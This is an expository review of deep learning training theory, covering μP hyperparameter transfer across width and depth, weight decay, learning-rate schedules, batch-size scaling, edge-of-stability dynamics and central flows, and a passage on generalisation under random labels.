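Smaller experiments give cleaner evidence. Yang and colleagues tuned a translation model with 40 million parameters both directly and through a proxy a quarter as wide, using the same amount of compute for each method and repeating each search 25 times. The median BLEU score, which measures translation quality, was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with the proxy. When they copied the proxy's settings without μP, training diverged. They also used a 13-million-parameter proxy to tune BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, and lowered its test loss from 1.731 to 1.683.

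They did not expect every setting to transfer. The right amount of regularisation, including weight decay, depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Weight decay later turned out to matter for the learning rate too.

### Extending the rule to depth

Large models are usually deeper as well as wider. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running sum h, and some parameterisations shrink that output as the number of blocks L grows:

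h → h + L^(−α)·F(h).

Suppose that training changes the outputs of all L blocks in the same direction. The total change in h is then L^(1−α) times the change in a single F, so each F must change by about L^(α−1) to keep the total change constant. With α = 1, each block can change by the same amount whatever the network's depth. With α = ½, going from 2 blocks to 128 reduces the change per block eightfold. In very deep networks, each block would then stay close to its linearisation, even while the whole network's features change.

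Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, call the version with α = 1 CompleteP. They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed stable across depths under CompleteP, but shifted under the standard scheme, under μP without a depth correction, and with α = ½. Earlier work had argued that no α allowed transfer across depth.

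Dey and colleagues also trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The loss was then much less sensitive to the learning rate, although CompleteP remained the only reliable method. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than μP when each method used its best shape. With 179 layers it needed 34.4 per cent less, but a network that deep is unusual for its size. Meta's LLaMA-405B has over 200 times as many parameters but only 126 layers.

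### Why a narrow network is informative

The small proxy model must be wide enough to have nearly the same best learning rate as the large model. Its loss must also be clearly worse, because otherwise there is no reason to train the large model. Yang and colleagues found that such widths exist but had no theoretical explanation. Hayou proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) that the best learning rate of linear networks approaches a positive constant as the width grows. This result shows that transfer is possible in principle, but not how wide the proxy must be.

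Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly the best learning rate must converge as width grows for tuning on a small model to be worthwhile. Suppose that at width n the best achievable loss is about n^(−a) above its infinite-width limit, and the best learning rate is about n^(−b) away from its own limit. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so an error of n^(−b) in the learning rate raises the loss by about n^(−2b). If 2b is greater than a, the extra loss from copying the learning rate shrinks faster than the benefit of extra width. Tuning a small model then uses a large computing budget more efficiently than tuning the final model directly.

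For example, with a = b = 1, one hyperparameter and training computation proportional to n², their formula implies that a hundredfold increase in computation reduces the excess loss about 6-fold with direct tuning and 10-fold with transfer. Ghosh and colleagues proved that transfer is fast in this sense for one simple model, a regression on random features in which the hyperparameter is the penalty on squared weights.

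μP does not guarantee fast transfer. In another experiment, a two-layer ReLU network had to decide whether a random point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a ball. The best learning rate still drifted upwards at widths in the thousands, and the estimated rates gave no advantage over direct tuning. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the target is to blame, because approximating it well takes a very large number of units.

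The best learning rate transferred much better between widths in language models. With μP and Adam, the best learning rate for a four-layer transformer of width 128 was almost optimal at width 2,048. To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split the fall in the loss into contributions from different directions in each weight matrix. They first averaged the weights over recent steps to remove oscillations. The product of gradient and weight change then gave a close estimate of how much each step lowered the loss, and they ranked directions by how much each contributed to that reduction.

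The top 60 directions accounted for most of the decrease, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The contribution of the remaining directions was larger in wider networks, especially late in training, but depended less on the learning rate. This would explain how a narrow network can have the right learning rate and still have a worse loss. Ghosh and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative, since measuring the rates a and b in realistic models would take too much compute.

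With Muon on the same model and data, the loss reduction was spread over more directions, the best learning rate shifted more, and the best learning rate from width 128 did noticeably worse at large widths than the best one there. How well the learning rate transfers therefore depends on the optimiser and the data as well as the scaling rule.

### How much of the credit belongs to weight decay

The derivation of the 1/n rule covers the first step, when the weights are random and the update aligns with the inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how long these conditions last when LLaMA-type models train with AdamW. μP rests on the assumption that, for a given relative change in the weights, the relative change in a layer's output grows like √n. In their runs this was true only briefly before the two relative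 changes became about equal at every width. Continuing to shrink the updates of wider networks therefore made their features change too slowly.

Batch size helps explain why μP's assumption holds only at first. When a layer of width n is updated on a batch of B examples, each example's own gradient changes the output on that example by an amount proportional to n, because it aligns fully with the input. If the gradients are uncorrelated, each of the other examples contributes a random term proportional to √n. Together these terms add up to about √(Bn), which is √(B/n) times the example's own contribution. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, this ratio is about 23. The infinite-width theory fixes the batch size while n grows, so the ratio vanishes. Early in training, the gradients of different examples are strongly correlated, which is why the assumption holds then.

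Weight decay compensates for this later in training. In the usual implementation of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. This shrinks the squared length of the weight vector by about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step, while the updates add about η² per weight. The two effects balance when ‖w‖² is proportional to η/λ. The size of an update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ), so it depends only on the product of the two settings.

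Suppose μP lowers η from 0.0032 in a narrow network to 0.0001 in a wide one, and λ stays at 0.1. Once the balance is reached, the relative update is 5.7 times smaller in the wide network. If λ rises to 3.2 in the wide network, the product ηλ is unchanged, and both networks end up with the same relative update. Keeping ηλ fixed in this way is called independent weight decay. Several groups had already found by experiment that μP needs it. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on models with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, where learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the standard kind.

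On this account, μP's smaller learning rate mostly acts as a longer warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from a low value. Kosson and colleagues tested this by leaving out μP's scaling. Transfer was poor with ordinary linear warm-ups, even those lasting half the run, but good with an additional exponential warm-up that started the wider network at a proportionally lower rate. The additional warm-up could need tuning, and training was less stable at high learning rates.

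Learning rates can transfer without weight decay, as they did in the 300-million-token runs by Dey and colleagues. They also transferred to some extent without it in the longer runs by Kosson and colleagues, who explain that weights without decay keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, which again makes relative updates similar across widths. The best reading of these results is that the 1/n rule is correct early in training and that something else must cancel it later. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind μP is asymptotic and does not fully explain μP's success.

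### The loss drop when the learning rate decays

Developers also change the learning rate during training, so a single number is not enough to specify a run. For years they usually used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave and requires fixing the length of the run in advance. A newer schedule keeps the learning rate constant after warm-up and lowers it to zero only near the end, often over the last fifth of the run. Developers can extend the constant phase as long as they like. The loss typically falls slowly during this phase and then drops sharply once the decay begins.

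Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found the same shape in a theorem about SGD on convex losses. The learning rate at step t is γηₜ, where γ is the base rate and ηₜ the schedule. Let D be the distance from the initial weights to a reference point x*, and let G bound the typical size of the gradients. Sₖ and Qₖ are the sums of ηₜ and ηₜ² from step k to the last step T. The expected loss after T steps then exceeds the loss at x* by at most

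D²/(2γS₁) + (γG²/2)·(Q₁/S₁ + R), with R = Σₖ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁)·(Qₖ/Sₖ),

where k runs from 1 to T − 1.

The first term shrinks as training covers more distance. The second comes from the size of the gradients and contains R, which produces the drop, because the bound is for the final weights rather than an average over the run. With a constant schedule, a step with j steps after it contributes 1/j to R, so R grows like ln T. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero over the last M steps, each of these steps contributes only about 4/(3M), so together they contribute about 4/3, however long the run is.

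The table gives the bound for 10,000 steps with D = G = 1 and γ = 0.0051, the best base learning rate for a decay over the last fifth of the steps.

| Point in the run | Distance term | Gradient term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8,000, before the decay | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Step 10,000 without decay | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Step 10,000 after the decay | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

The one-parameter loss |x| shows the same effect. Away from the minimum, its gradient is always 1 or −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter can jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. It gets closer to zero only if the steps shrink. Schaipp and colleagues found that the drop in the bound is clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero during training.

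Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound with the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter Llama-type model trained with AdamW, and the curves had very similar shapes for both schedules and several training lengths. The theory also predicts that the best base rate for a run of T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so it halves when the run is four times as long, and that it is about twice as high for cosine as for the constant-then-decay schedule. Both predictions match earlier experiments. They then used the theory to choose learning rates for models with 124 and 210 million parameters, including converting the best rate for one schedule into the best rate for another. When they extended a finished run, the schedule they derived from the theory gave a noticeably lower loss than keeping the old learning rate.

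The convex theorem's fit is surprising because the loss of a language model is not convex and AdamW is not SGD. The theorem may fit because its proof only needs the convexity inequality to hold between points on the training path and between those points and x*. A loss could approximately satisfy this along one path without being convex elsewhere. The comparison is also a fairly weak test, since it concerns the shape of the curve and not the actual loss. The bound does not include curvature, although in real networks the learning rate limits how sharp the loss can become.

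Schaipp and colleagues computed worst-case examples numerically for runs of 60 steps and found the drop there too, so it is not just an artefact of a loose upper bound. Another explanation describes the loss as a river valley, in which large steps bounce between the walls while making progress along the river, and the decay lets the weights settle to the bottom. This is compatible with the convex account, which also attributes the drop to shrinking steps that were too large for the weights to settle. Similar loss curves alone cannot show which description of the landscape is right.

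### Changing the batch size

When developers change the batch size, they also have to adjust the learning rate. For SGD, they usually change both by the same factor. Two small-batch steps with gradients g₁ and g₂ move the weights by −η(g₁ + g₂). If the weights barely change between those steps, one step on the combined batch uses the average gradient, (g₁ + g₂)/2, and so requires a learning rate of 2η to make the same movement.

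Simon and colleagues cite work from 2022 arguing that Adam's learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. When noise dominates the gradients, a batch four times as large halves their typical size. Adam divides by this size, so at a fixed learning rate its average movement per step doubles. Doubling the learning rate as well gives the fourfold movement needed to cover the same distance in a quarter of the steps.

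These rules do not determine the batch size. Training with larger batches takes fewer steps but uses more examples in total. A simple model from 2018 describes this trade-off with a critical batch size. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Much larger batches save few further steps, and much smaller ones save little further computation.

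### Does this show that theory is useful?

Simon and colleagues count hyperparameter transfer among the evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that developers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Kosson and colleagues note that many language models with published recipes used variants of μP. The public evidence they cite for commercial models is less direct. Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a central μP paper.

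Sceptics accept that μP has been useful but doubt that its success is strong evidence for deep learning theory as a whole. An engineer could find the 1/n rule by plotting the best learning rate against width, or derive it from a toy model in a few lines, as above. They add that most of the theory explains results that were already known and that, apart from μP, it has changed little in practice.

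The history of these methods partly supports the sceptics. Practitioners found the constant-then-decay schedule and the need for independent weight decay before anyone explained them. Kosson and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which standard initial weights with a separate learning rate for each layer transferred at least as well as full μP. Simon himself describes teams at large laboratories that measure such scaling relationships and only then ask theorists to explain them. But the sceptics go too far if they refuse to count a rule as theory just because its derivation is short. Theory also helped to identify CompleteP's scaling, which earlier work had dismissed, and experiments then confirmed it.

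Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. They argue that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that researchers now have far better systems for testing their ideas. They answer the objection that AI will understand itself before people do by arguing that human experts will probably remain involved in the breakthroughs, and that overseeing AI requires a theory people can follow. They do not expect theories of training to explain a model's goals or personality. They compare the study of those traits to psychology and their own work to physics.

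Another criticism is that theories of training are already sophisticated, so their failure to explain the abilities of large models suggests that the explanation lies in the structure of the data. No method can generalise on arbitrary data, so successful generalisation must reflect some regularity that the training data and new tasks share. But the same argument shows that the learner matters too, because a system with no suitable bias learns nothing even from well-structured data. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but think a theory of training is also needed.

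Research on learning-rate transfer supports their position. μP contains no information about the data, and it was enough to stop training from diverging when Yang and colleagues moved settings from small models to large ones. But with the same rule and optimiser, Ghosh and colleagues found fast transfer on text and slow transfer on the ball problem. No current theory predicts from a dataset whether transfer will be fast or slow.

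## Training at the edge of stability

The convex theory of learning-rate schedules leaves out curvature. In full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, the limit above which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss. The sharpness then stays close to that value while the loss keeps falling.

### The rise to 2/η

Cohen and colleagues documented this behaviour in 2021. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. They first trained it with η = 2/600, small enough that the sharpness stayed below the limit of 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose continually until the network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly. They named this tendency progressive sharpening.

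With η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and the sharpness crossed it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, the eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue, and the oscillations grew as they would on a quadratic loss. For about 215 steps they were too small to visibly affect the loss, which then spiked. The network's loss came back down, whereas a quadratic loss would have kept growing. It then kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

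The sharpness levels off because the learning rate limits it, not because the network has finished sharpening. In another run, Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300.

Momentum gives a further test because it changes the limit on sharpness. It adds part of the previous steps to each new one, and a setting β controls how much. For a quadratic loss, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η with Polyak momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) with the Nesterov version. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, these limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum. For every β that Cohen and colleagues tried, the sharpness rose to the corresponding limit and levelled off there.

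A small enough learning rate avoids the edge, but training then takes longer. In one comparison using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a run that stayed below the limit took 3,700 steps, while a run at a larger learning rate took 1,000. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues found that the learning rates needed to stay below the limit were unreasonably small.

Cross-entropy also produces an exception to progressive sharpening: the sharpness typically drops late in training, because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output shrinks as the network becomes confident. In the two-class case, this derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

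### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

In their 2024 work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues followed the process in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 near step 2,900. The weights started to oscillate, the loss rose, and then the sharpness fell quickly below 200. The oscillations then shrank, and the sharpness began to rise again.

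A second-order approximation of the loss cannot explain the fall, because it treats the curvature as constant. Damian, Nichani and Lee found the explanation in the third-order term, an effect they called self-stabilisation. Let w̄ be the point around which the weights oscillate, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it and S the sharpness. The gradient at the actual weights is then approximately

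∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

Here ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction where the sharpness rises fastest. The terms produce the following cycle:

1. Progressive sharpening raises S above 2/η.
2. The term xSu then makes each step overshoot, so x changes sign and grows.
3. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign whichever side of w̄ the weights are on, so its effect accumulates. Each step also acts as a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, of size ½ηx².
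4. When x is large enough, this push outweighs progressive sharpening and S falls below 2/η.
5. The oscillation shrinks, the push fades with the square of x, and S can rise again.

The two-weight network abx, with x = 1 and target 1, shows the middle of this cycle exactly. Each finite gradient step shrinks a² − b² by a fraction proportional to the squared error. At a zero-loss solution, the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), which falls as a² − b² approaches zero. Any oscillation in the error therefore moves training towards a flatter solution. At the limit, the third-order term predicts the same rate of decrease.

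The table shows gradient descent from (4.6, 0.2) with η = 0.1, which puts the limit at 20. The last column gives the sharpness of the zero-loss solution that has the same a² − b² as the current point. The error changes sign at every step, but the table includes only even-numbered steps.

| Step | Error | Loss | Sharpness of the nearby solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 21.2 |
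| 20 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 20.8 |
| 26 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 19.4 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 18.7 |

The loss rises more than a hundredfold, but the oscillation stops growing as soon as the sharpness falls below 20. Training then settles near (4.3, 0.23). This network goes through the cycle only once because gradient flow conserves a² − b², so nothing pushes the sharpness back up along the line of solutions. In the vision transformer, progressive sharpening repeatedly restarted the cycle.

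### The central flow

Predicting every oscillation is difficult, especially when several Hessian eigenvalues are at the limit. In the vision transformer, a second eigenvalue reached 200 near step 3,600. With k oscillating directions, the number of interacting quantities grows as k², and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore derived an equation for the average path of the weights, which they call the central flow.

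For a single oscillating direction, the derivation starts from the expansion above. Averaged over a few oscillations, x is zero, so the term xSu disappears. The average of x² is not zero. Writing σ² for this average and w for the averaged weights gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where t now counts steps, so η appears in the equation. The sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇S‖².

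The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the effect of the oscillations. Since the sharpness stays near 2/η at the edge, Cohen and colleagues set this rate to zero and solved for σ²:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

If gradient flow would lower the sharpness, this formula gives a negative σ², which is impossible because σ² is an average of squares. The central flow then has σ² = 0, so it becomes ordinary gradient flow and leaves the edge.

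Suppose the downhill direction −∇L is (0.3, 0.4) and ∇S is (0, 2000). Then σ² is 0.0004 and ½σ²∇S is (0, 0.4), which cancels the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness, so the weights move along (0.3, 0). The loss at the averaged weights falls by 0.09η per step, compared with 0.25η under gradient flow. In general, Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never rises and never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

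The loss that a developer sees is higher than the loss on the central flow, because the actual weights oscillate around that average path. With curvature 2/η, the oscillations add ½·(2/η)·σ², or σ²/η, to the average loss. In the example with η = 0.01, they add 0.04. Cohen and colleagues liken the loss on the central flow to the loss after the learning rate has decayed. The drop in loss at the end of a schedule would then come partly from removing this extra term, much as in the river-valley picture.

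When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine it uniquely: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the weights may oscillate only along directions at the limit, and no variance may be negative.

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a more recent sequence model. The vision networks were trained on part of CIFAR-10 and the sequence models on a sorting task. In most runs, the weights stayed close to the central flow for a long time but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. The match in oscillation size is strong evidence because the formula for σ² has no adjustable constants. But the derivation assumes, based on observation, that the sharpness stops at 2/η, so the central flow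 explains the consequences of this behaviour better than its cause.

The central flow's predictions became less accurate at larger learning rates. At very large ones, real training sometimes diverged partway through, which the central flow never does. The predictions were also less accurate when the gradient had large spikes, or when the network used ReLU units or other components whose slope changes abruptly. They were often worse with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, than with the squared loss. The theory leaves out random batches and momentum. Computing the flow requires the sharpest directions and the gradients of their curvatures at every step, which is feasible only for small networks.

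In this account, the learning rate sets both the speed of training, as in classical theory, and the largest curvature that the weights can settle into. A larger learning rate therefore moves the weights faster but confines them to a flatter region. For full-batch gradient descent, Cohen and colleagues found that the gain in speed usually outweighs this restriction, as long as training does not diverge.

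### What RMSProp does at the edge

RMSProp is Adam without momentum, so it rescales the current gradient instead of a running average of gradients. Practitioners often say that this rescaling adapts the steps to the curvature, although the algorithm never computes a second derivative. Cohen and colleagues show that the information about curvature comes from the oscillations at the edge of stability.

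The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified version with one running average ν for the whole network. It averages ‖∇L‖² and takes steps of size η/√ν, so training is stable when ηS/√ν is below 2. Above that value the weights oscillate, which has two effects. The third-order push lowers S, as in gradient descent. The oscillations also enlarge the gradients, which raises ν and shortens the steps. Both effects bring ηS/√ν back to 2, and so

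η/√ν = 2/S.

The actual step size therefore stays close to the largest stable one. At a sharpness of 400, it is 0.005, whatever η the developer has chosen.

The learning rate η still matters because it controls how strongly the oscillations push towards lower sharpness. In the extreme case where ν keeps only the latest gradient, σ² is about η²/4, so doubling η makes the push four times as strong. Cohen and colleagues also ran a version of the flow with the same step size, 2/S, but without the push. It reduced the loss faster at first, but later fell behind because it entered sharper regions, where its steps were smaller. A larger η can thus speed up training indirectly, by leading the weights to regions where longer steps are stable.

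Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each weight. Cohen and colleagues show that, once RMSProp's running averages have adjusted to the current weights, these step sizes minimise the sum of their inverses plus a second term proportional to 1/η², subject to training remaining stable. The first term favours long steps. The second favours step sizes that reduce the loss more slowly, and leaving it out gave faster progress at the points that Cohen and colleagues examined. Even with the second term, RMSProp's step sizes usually gave faster progress than gradient descent at its largest stable learning rate, but there were exceptions, especially when η was small.

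This differs from the view of Adam as sign descent, which assumes that the gradient changes slowly. At the edge of stability, the gradient along the sharp directions reverses from step to step, and the running average reflects the size of those reversals. Momentum would cancel many of these reversals in Adam's steps, so the RMSProp result does not apply directly to Adam.

### Random batches change the limit

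Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that when training uses random batches (SGD), the sharpness does not settle at any particular value, although it tends to be lower with larger learning rates and smaller batches. This is because each batch has its own curvature.

A one-parameter loss is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the curvature A varies randomly from batch to batch, with mean S and variance V. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηA. The average of the squared factor is

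(1 − ηS)² + η²V,

which is below 1 only if η is below 2/(S + V/S). If S = 100 and every batch has the same curvature, the limit on η is 0.02. If the curvature has a standard deviation of 100, the limit is 0.01. Batches four times as large would cut the variance to a quarter and raise the limit to 0.016. With small batches, training therefore becomes unstable while the average sharpness is still well below 2/η.

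In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano proposed replacing the ordinary sharpness with batch sharpness, which measures curvature on individual batches. In experiments mostly on small image classifiers, they reported that batch sharpness hovers around 2/η under SGD. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, object that this definition does not reduce to the original one when the batch is the full training set. They instead define training as being at the edge if a slightly higher learning rate would make a quadratic approximation of the loss diverge, given the optimiser and the random batches in use.

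### Does language-model pretraining reach the edge?

Cai and colleagues applied this definition to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs. The models were GPT-like, with 43 million to 787 million parameters, and were trained with AdamW, mostly on web text. Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but many others were not.

1. Replace the loss on every batch with its second-order approximation at the checkpoint.
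2. Run AdamW on these approximations for 25 or 50 steps, with its rescaling of each weight held fixed. Repeat this with several learning rates around the one used in training, and with the same batches each time.
3. Find the lowest learning rate at which the weights move explosively far from the checkpoint, and divide it by the training learning rate. Cai and colleagues call this ratio q and count the checkpoint as being at the edge if q is between 0.9 and 1.1.

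Negative curvature complicates the test. Along a direction with curvature −c, each step of gradient descent on the quadratic approximation multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1 + ηc. This factor is above 1 at any learning rate η, so a lower learning rate slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it. The Hessian of the language models almost always had directions of negative curvature, yet real training remained stable.

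Cai and colleagues call a checkpoint "edge of convexity" when its strongest negative curvature is at most a tenth of its strongest positive curvature. To separate the effect of negative curvature from the edge of stability, they estimated the strongest negative curvature and added a penalty just large enough to cancel it. At one checkpoint of the smallest model, where the estimate was about 408, simulations without the penalty showed no clear threshold in the learning rate. With a penalty of 408 the threshold was sharp, and it remained visible with a penalty of 600, so the result did not depend on a precise estimate.

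The negative curvature also has to be estimated from the average loss rather than from a single batch. Cai and colleagues compared ten batches at the same checkpoint and found that the most positively curved directions were nearly the same, while the most negatively curved ones were almost perpendicular to one another. The negative curvature measured on a single batch is therefore mostly specific to that batch, and it overstates the negative curvature of the average loss. To avoid this, they drew a new batch at every step of the estimate.

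The experiments on the three larger models covered eight peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.04 and tested ten checkpoints from the constant phase of each run.

| Parameters | Checkpoints at the edge, three lowest peak rates | Highest peak rate that stayed near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 17 of 30 | 0.01 |
| 344 million | 18 of 30 | 0.005 |
| 787 million | 19 of 30 | 0.00125 |

About 60 per cent of the checkpoints at low learning rates were at the edge of stability by the strict criterion, and most of the others were close to it. For the largest model, q was between 0.9 and 1.2 at 29 of the 30 checkpoints.

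At higher peak rates, training went past the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was on average about a tenth of the learning rate in use, and the final loss was higher. Cai and colleagues associate this regime with learning rates well above the best one, but the best peak rate for their largest model, 0.0025, was already above the highest rate that stayed near the edge. At the five peak rates from 0.0025 upwards, q was below 0.9 at 44 of 50 checkpoints. The quadratic approximation's limit is therefore not a reliable guide to the best learning rate, at least at this size.

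Batch size also determined whether training reached the edge. Cai and colleagues trained the smallest model with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. With the two larger batch sizes, q stayed near 1 for most of the constant phase. With batches of 256, q was near 1 only at the first few checkpoints. From step 3,600 on, no learning rate in the tested range made the simulation for this batch size diverge.

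They then repeated the experiment on five datasets to find the batch size at which the edge appears. This batch size had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest batch size whose final loss was within 0.3 per cent of the best. The correlation suggests that the data influence both batch sizes, but neither was consistently larger, and five datasets are too few to establish a general law.

After the learning rate falls, training may permanently leave the edge of stability. The table shows what happened when Cai and colleagues abruptly cut the smallest model's learning rate to a fixed fraction of its peak.

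| Peak rate | Fraction kept | Checkpoints after the cut that were at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.7 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.7 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 0.7 | 0 of 36 |
| 0.002 | 0.6, 0.45 or 0.3 | none |

In the 2021 experiment with full batches, by contrast, the sharpness rose until it reached the new limit. The language models seem to have sharpened only enough to move part of the way back to the edge before the run ended. If their sharpness had not changed when the learning rate fell to 0.6 of its peak, q would have been about 1.7, but its median afterwards was 1.3. Many pretraining runs gradually decay the learning rate to zero, which also takes training away from the edge in the last phase.

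The simulations are approximations that last at most 50 steps and ignore changes in AdamW's rescaling. The accompanying theorem covers an average over many random runs, not the single run used in practice. Rare tokens can also distort the measurement. AdamW divides by a very small number for a token that has rarely appeared, so one appearance can dominate the curvature. Cai and colleagues therefore used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257 and removed about 6 per cent of the sequences from the data used for testing.

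The results support the claim that AdamW pretraining often runs near the edge of stability while the learning rate is high and the batches are large enough, but not the broader claim that pretraining in general does. It is an open question whether models with many billions of parameters behave the same way, and Cai and colleagues leave the Muon optimiser to future work.

### Why the sharpness rises, and what the limit excludes

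The central flow takes progressive sharpening as given, and Cohen and colleagues still described its cause as unexplained in 2024. One clue comes from the lazy limit of wide networks, where the neural tangent kernel K stays constant. For the squared loss, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at a zero-loss solution are those of K, so the sharpness cannot rise much in this limit. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, in shallower networks and on easier tasks. Sharpening therefore appears to depend on the changes in the network that lazy training leaves out.

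The two-weight network shows one way learning can raise K. In this network, K is a² + b², the squared length of the gradient of the output. It grows from 0.02 at (0.1, 0.1) to 2 at the solution (1, 1), because a larger weight in one layer makes the output more sensitive to the weight in the other. Practical networks also multiply layers together, and this may contribute to their sharpening. But this calculation does not explain why the sharpness of the VGG network rose more than 350-fold under gradient flow, or how the amount of sharpening depends on the data.

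A limit on curvature does not always affect the function a network computes. When gradient descent moved the two weights from (4.6, 0.2) to (4.3, 0.23), it found a flatter solution, but every zero-loss solution of that problem gives the function f(x) = x. The extra oscillations changed the weights of the two layers but not the final predictions.

In other cases the limit does rule out a function. If the target in the same network is 12, every solution has ab = 12, so its sharpness, a² + b², is at least 2ab = 24. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent cannot settle at any solution. With η = 0.05, the limit is 40 and stable solutions exist. Here the learning rate determines which functions training can settle on, as well as which weights represent them.

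For practical networks, the central flow gives the corresponding rule in terms of the loss. Training at the edge removes the part of each step that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. If a network can learn some feature only by becoming sharper, a high learning rate should delay or prevent learning it. The equations cannot identify such features because they depend on the network only through its loss, with no separate terms for the layers or the data. Cohen and colleagues can compute how a small network's predictions change along the flow, but they cannot yet predict which parts of a task the limit on sharpness will affect. In 2021 they also did not claim that flatter solutions are more accurate on new data.

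## Does the optimiser explain why networks generalise?

A network generalises if it is about as accurate on new data as on its training data. Researchers have often credited the optimiser with this. Vardi assumes that when a network is overparameterised, most solutions that fit the training data do badly on new data, so gradient descent must somehow tend to find the good ones. The rival view is that good solutions are so common that almost any search would find one.

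### The same networks on random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with the real labels and again with random ones, using the same optimiser settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for training without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Test, real labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
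| Small AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

Classical theory limits the test error by adding a penalty to the training error. The penalty measures how rich the network's set of possible functions is. Rademacher complexity, a standard choice, labels each training input +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the function that agrees best with the labels, and averages the agreement over many tosses. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect fit every time. For two classes, leaving out a small sampling term, the bound is

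test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity.

If a network can fit any labels, its complexity is 1, and the bound allows a test error of 100 per cent.

Any penalty that ignores the labels has the same problem. With random labels, the training error is zero and the test error is 90 per cent, so a valid penalty must be at least 90 percentage points. The penalty is the same for real labels, where the Inception network's test error was only 14 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability, which measures how much the trained network can change if one example changes, also ignores the labels.

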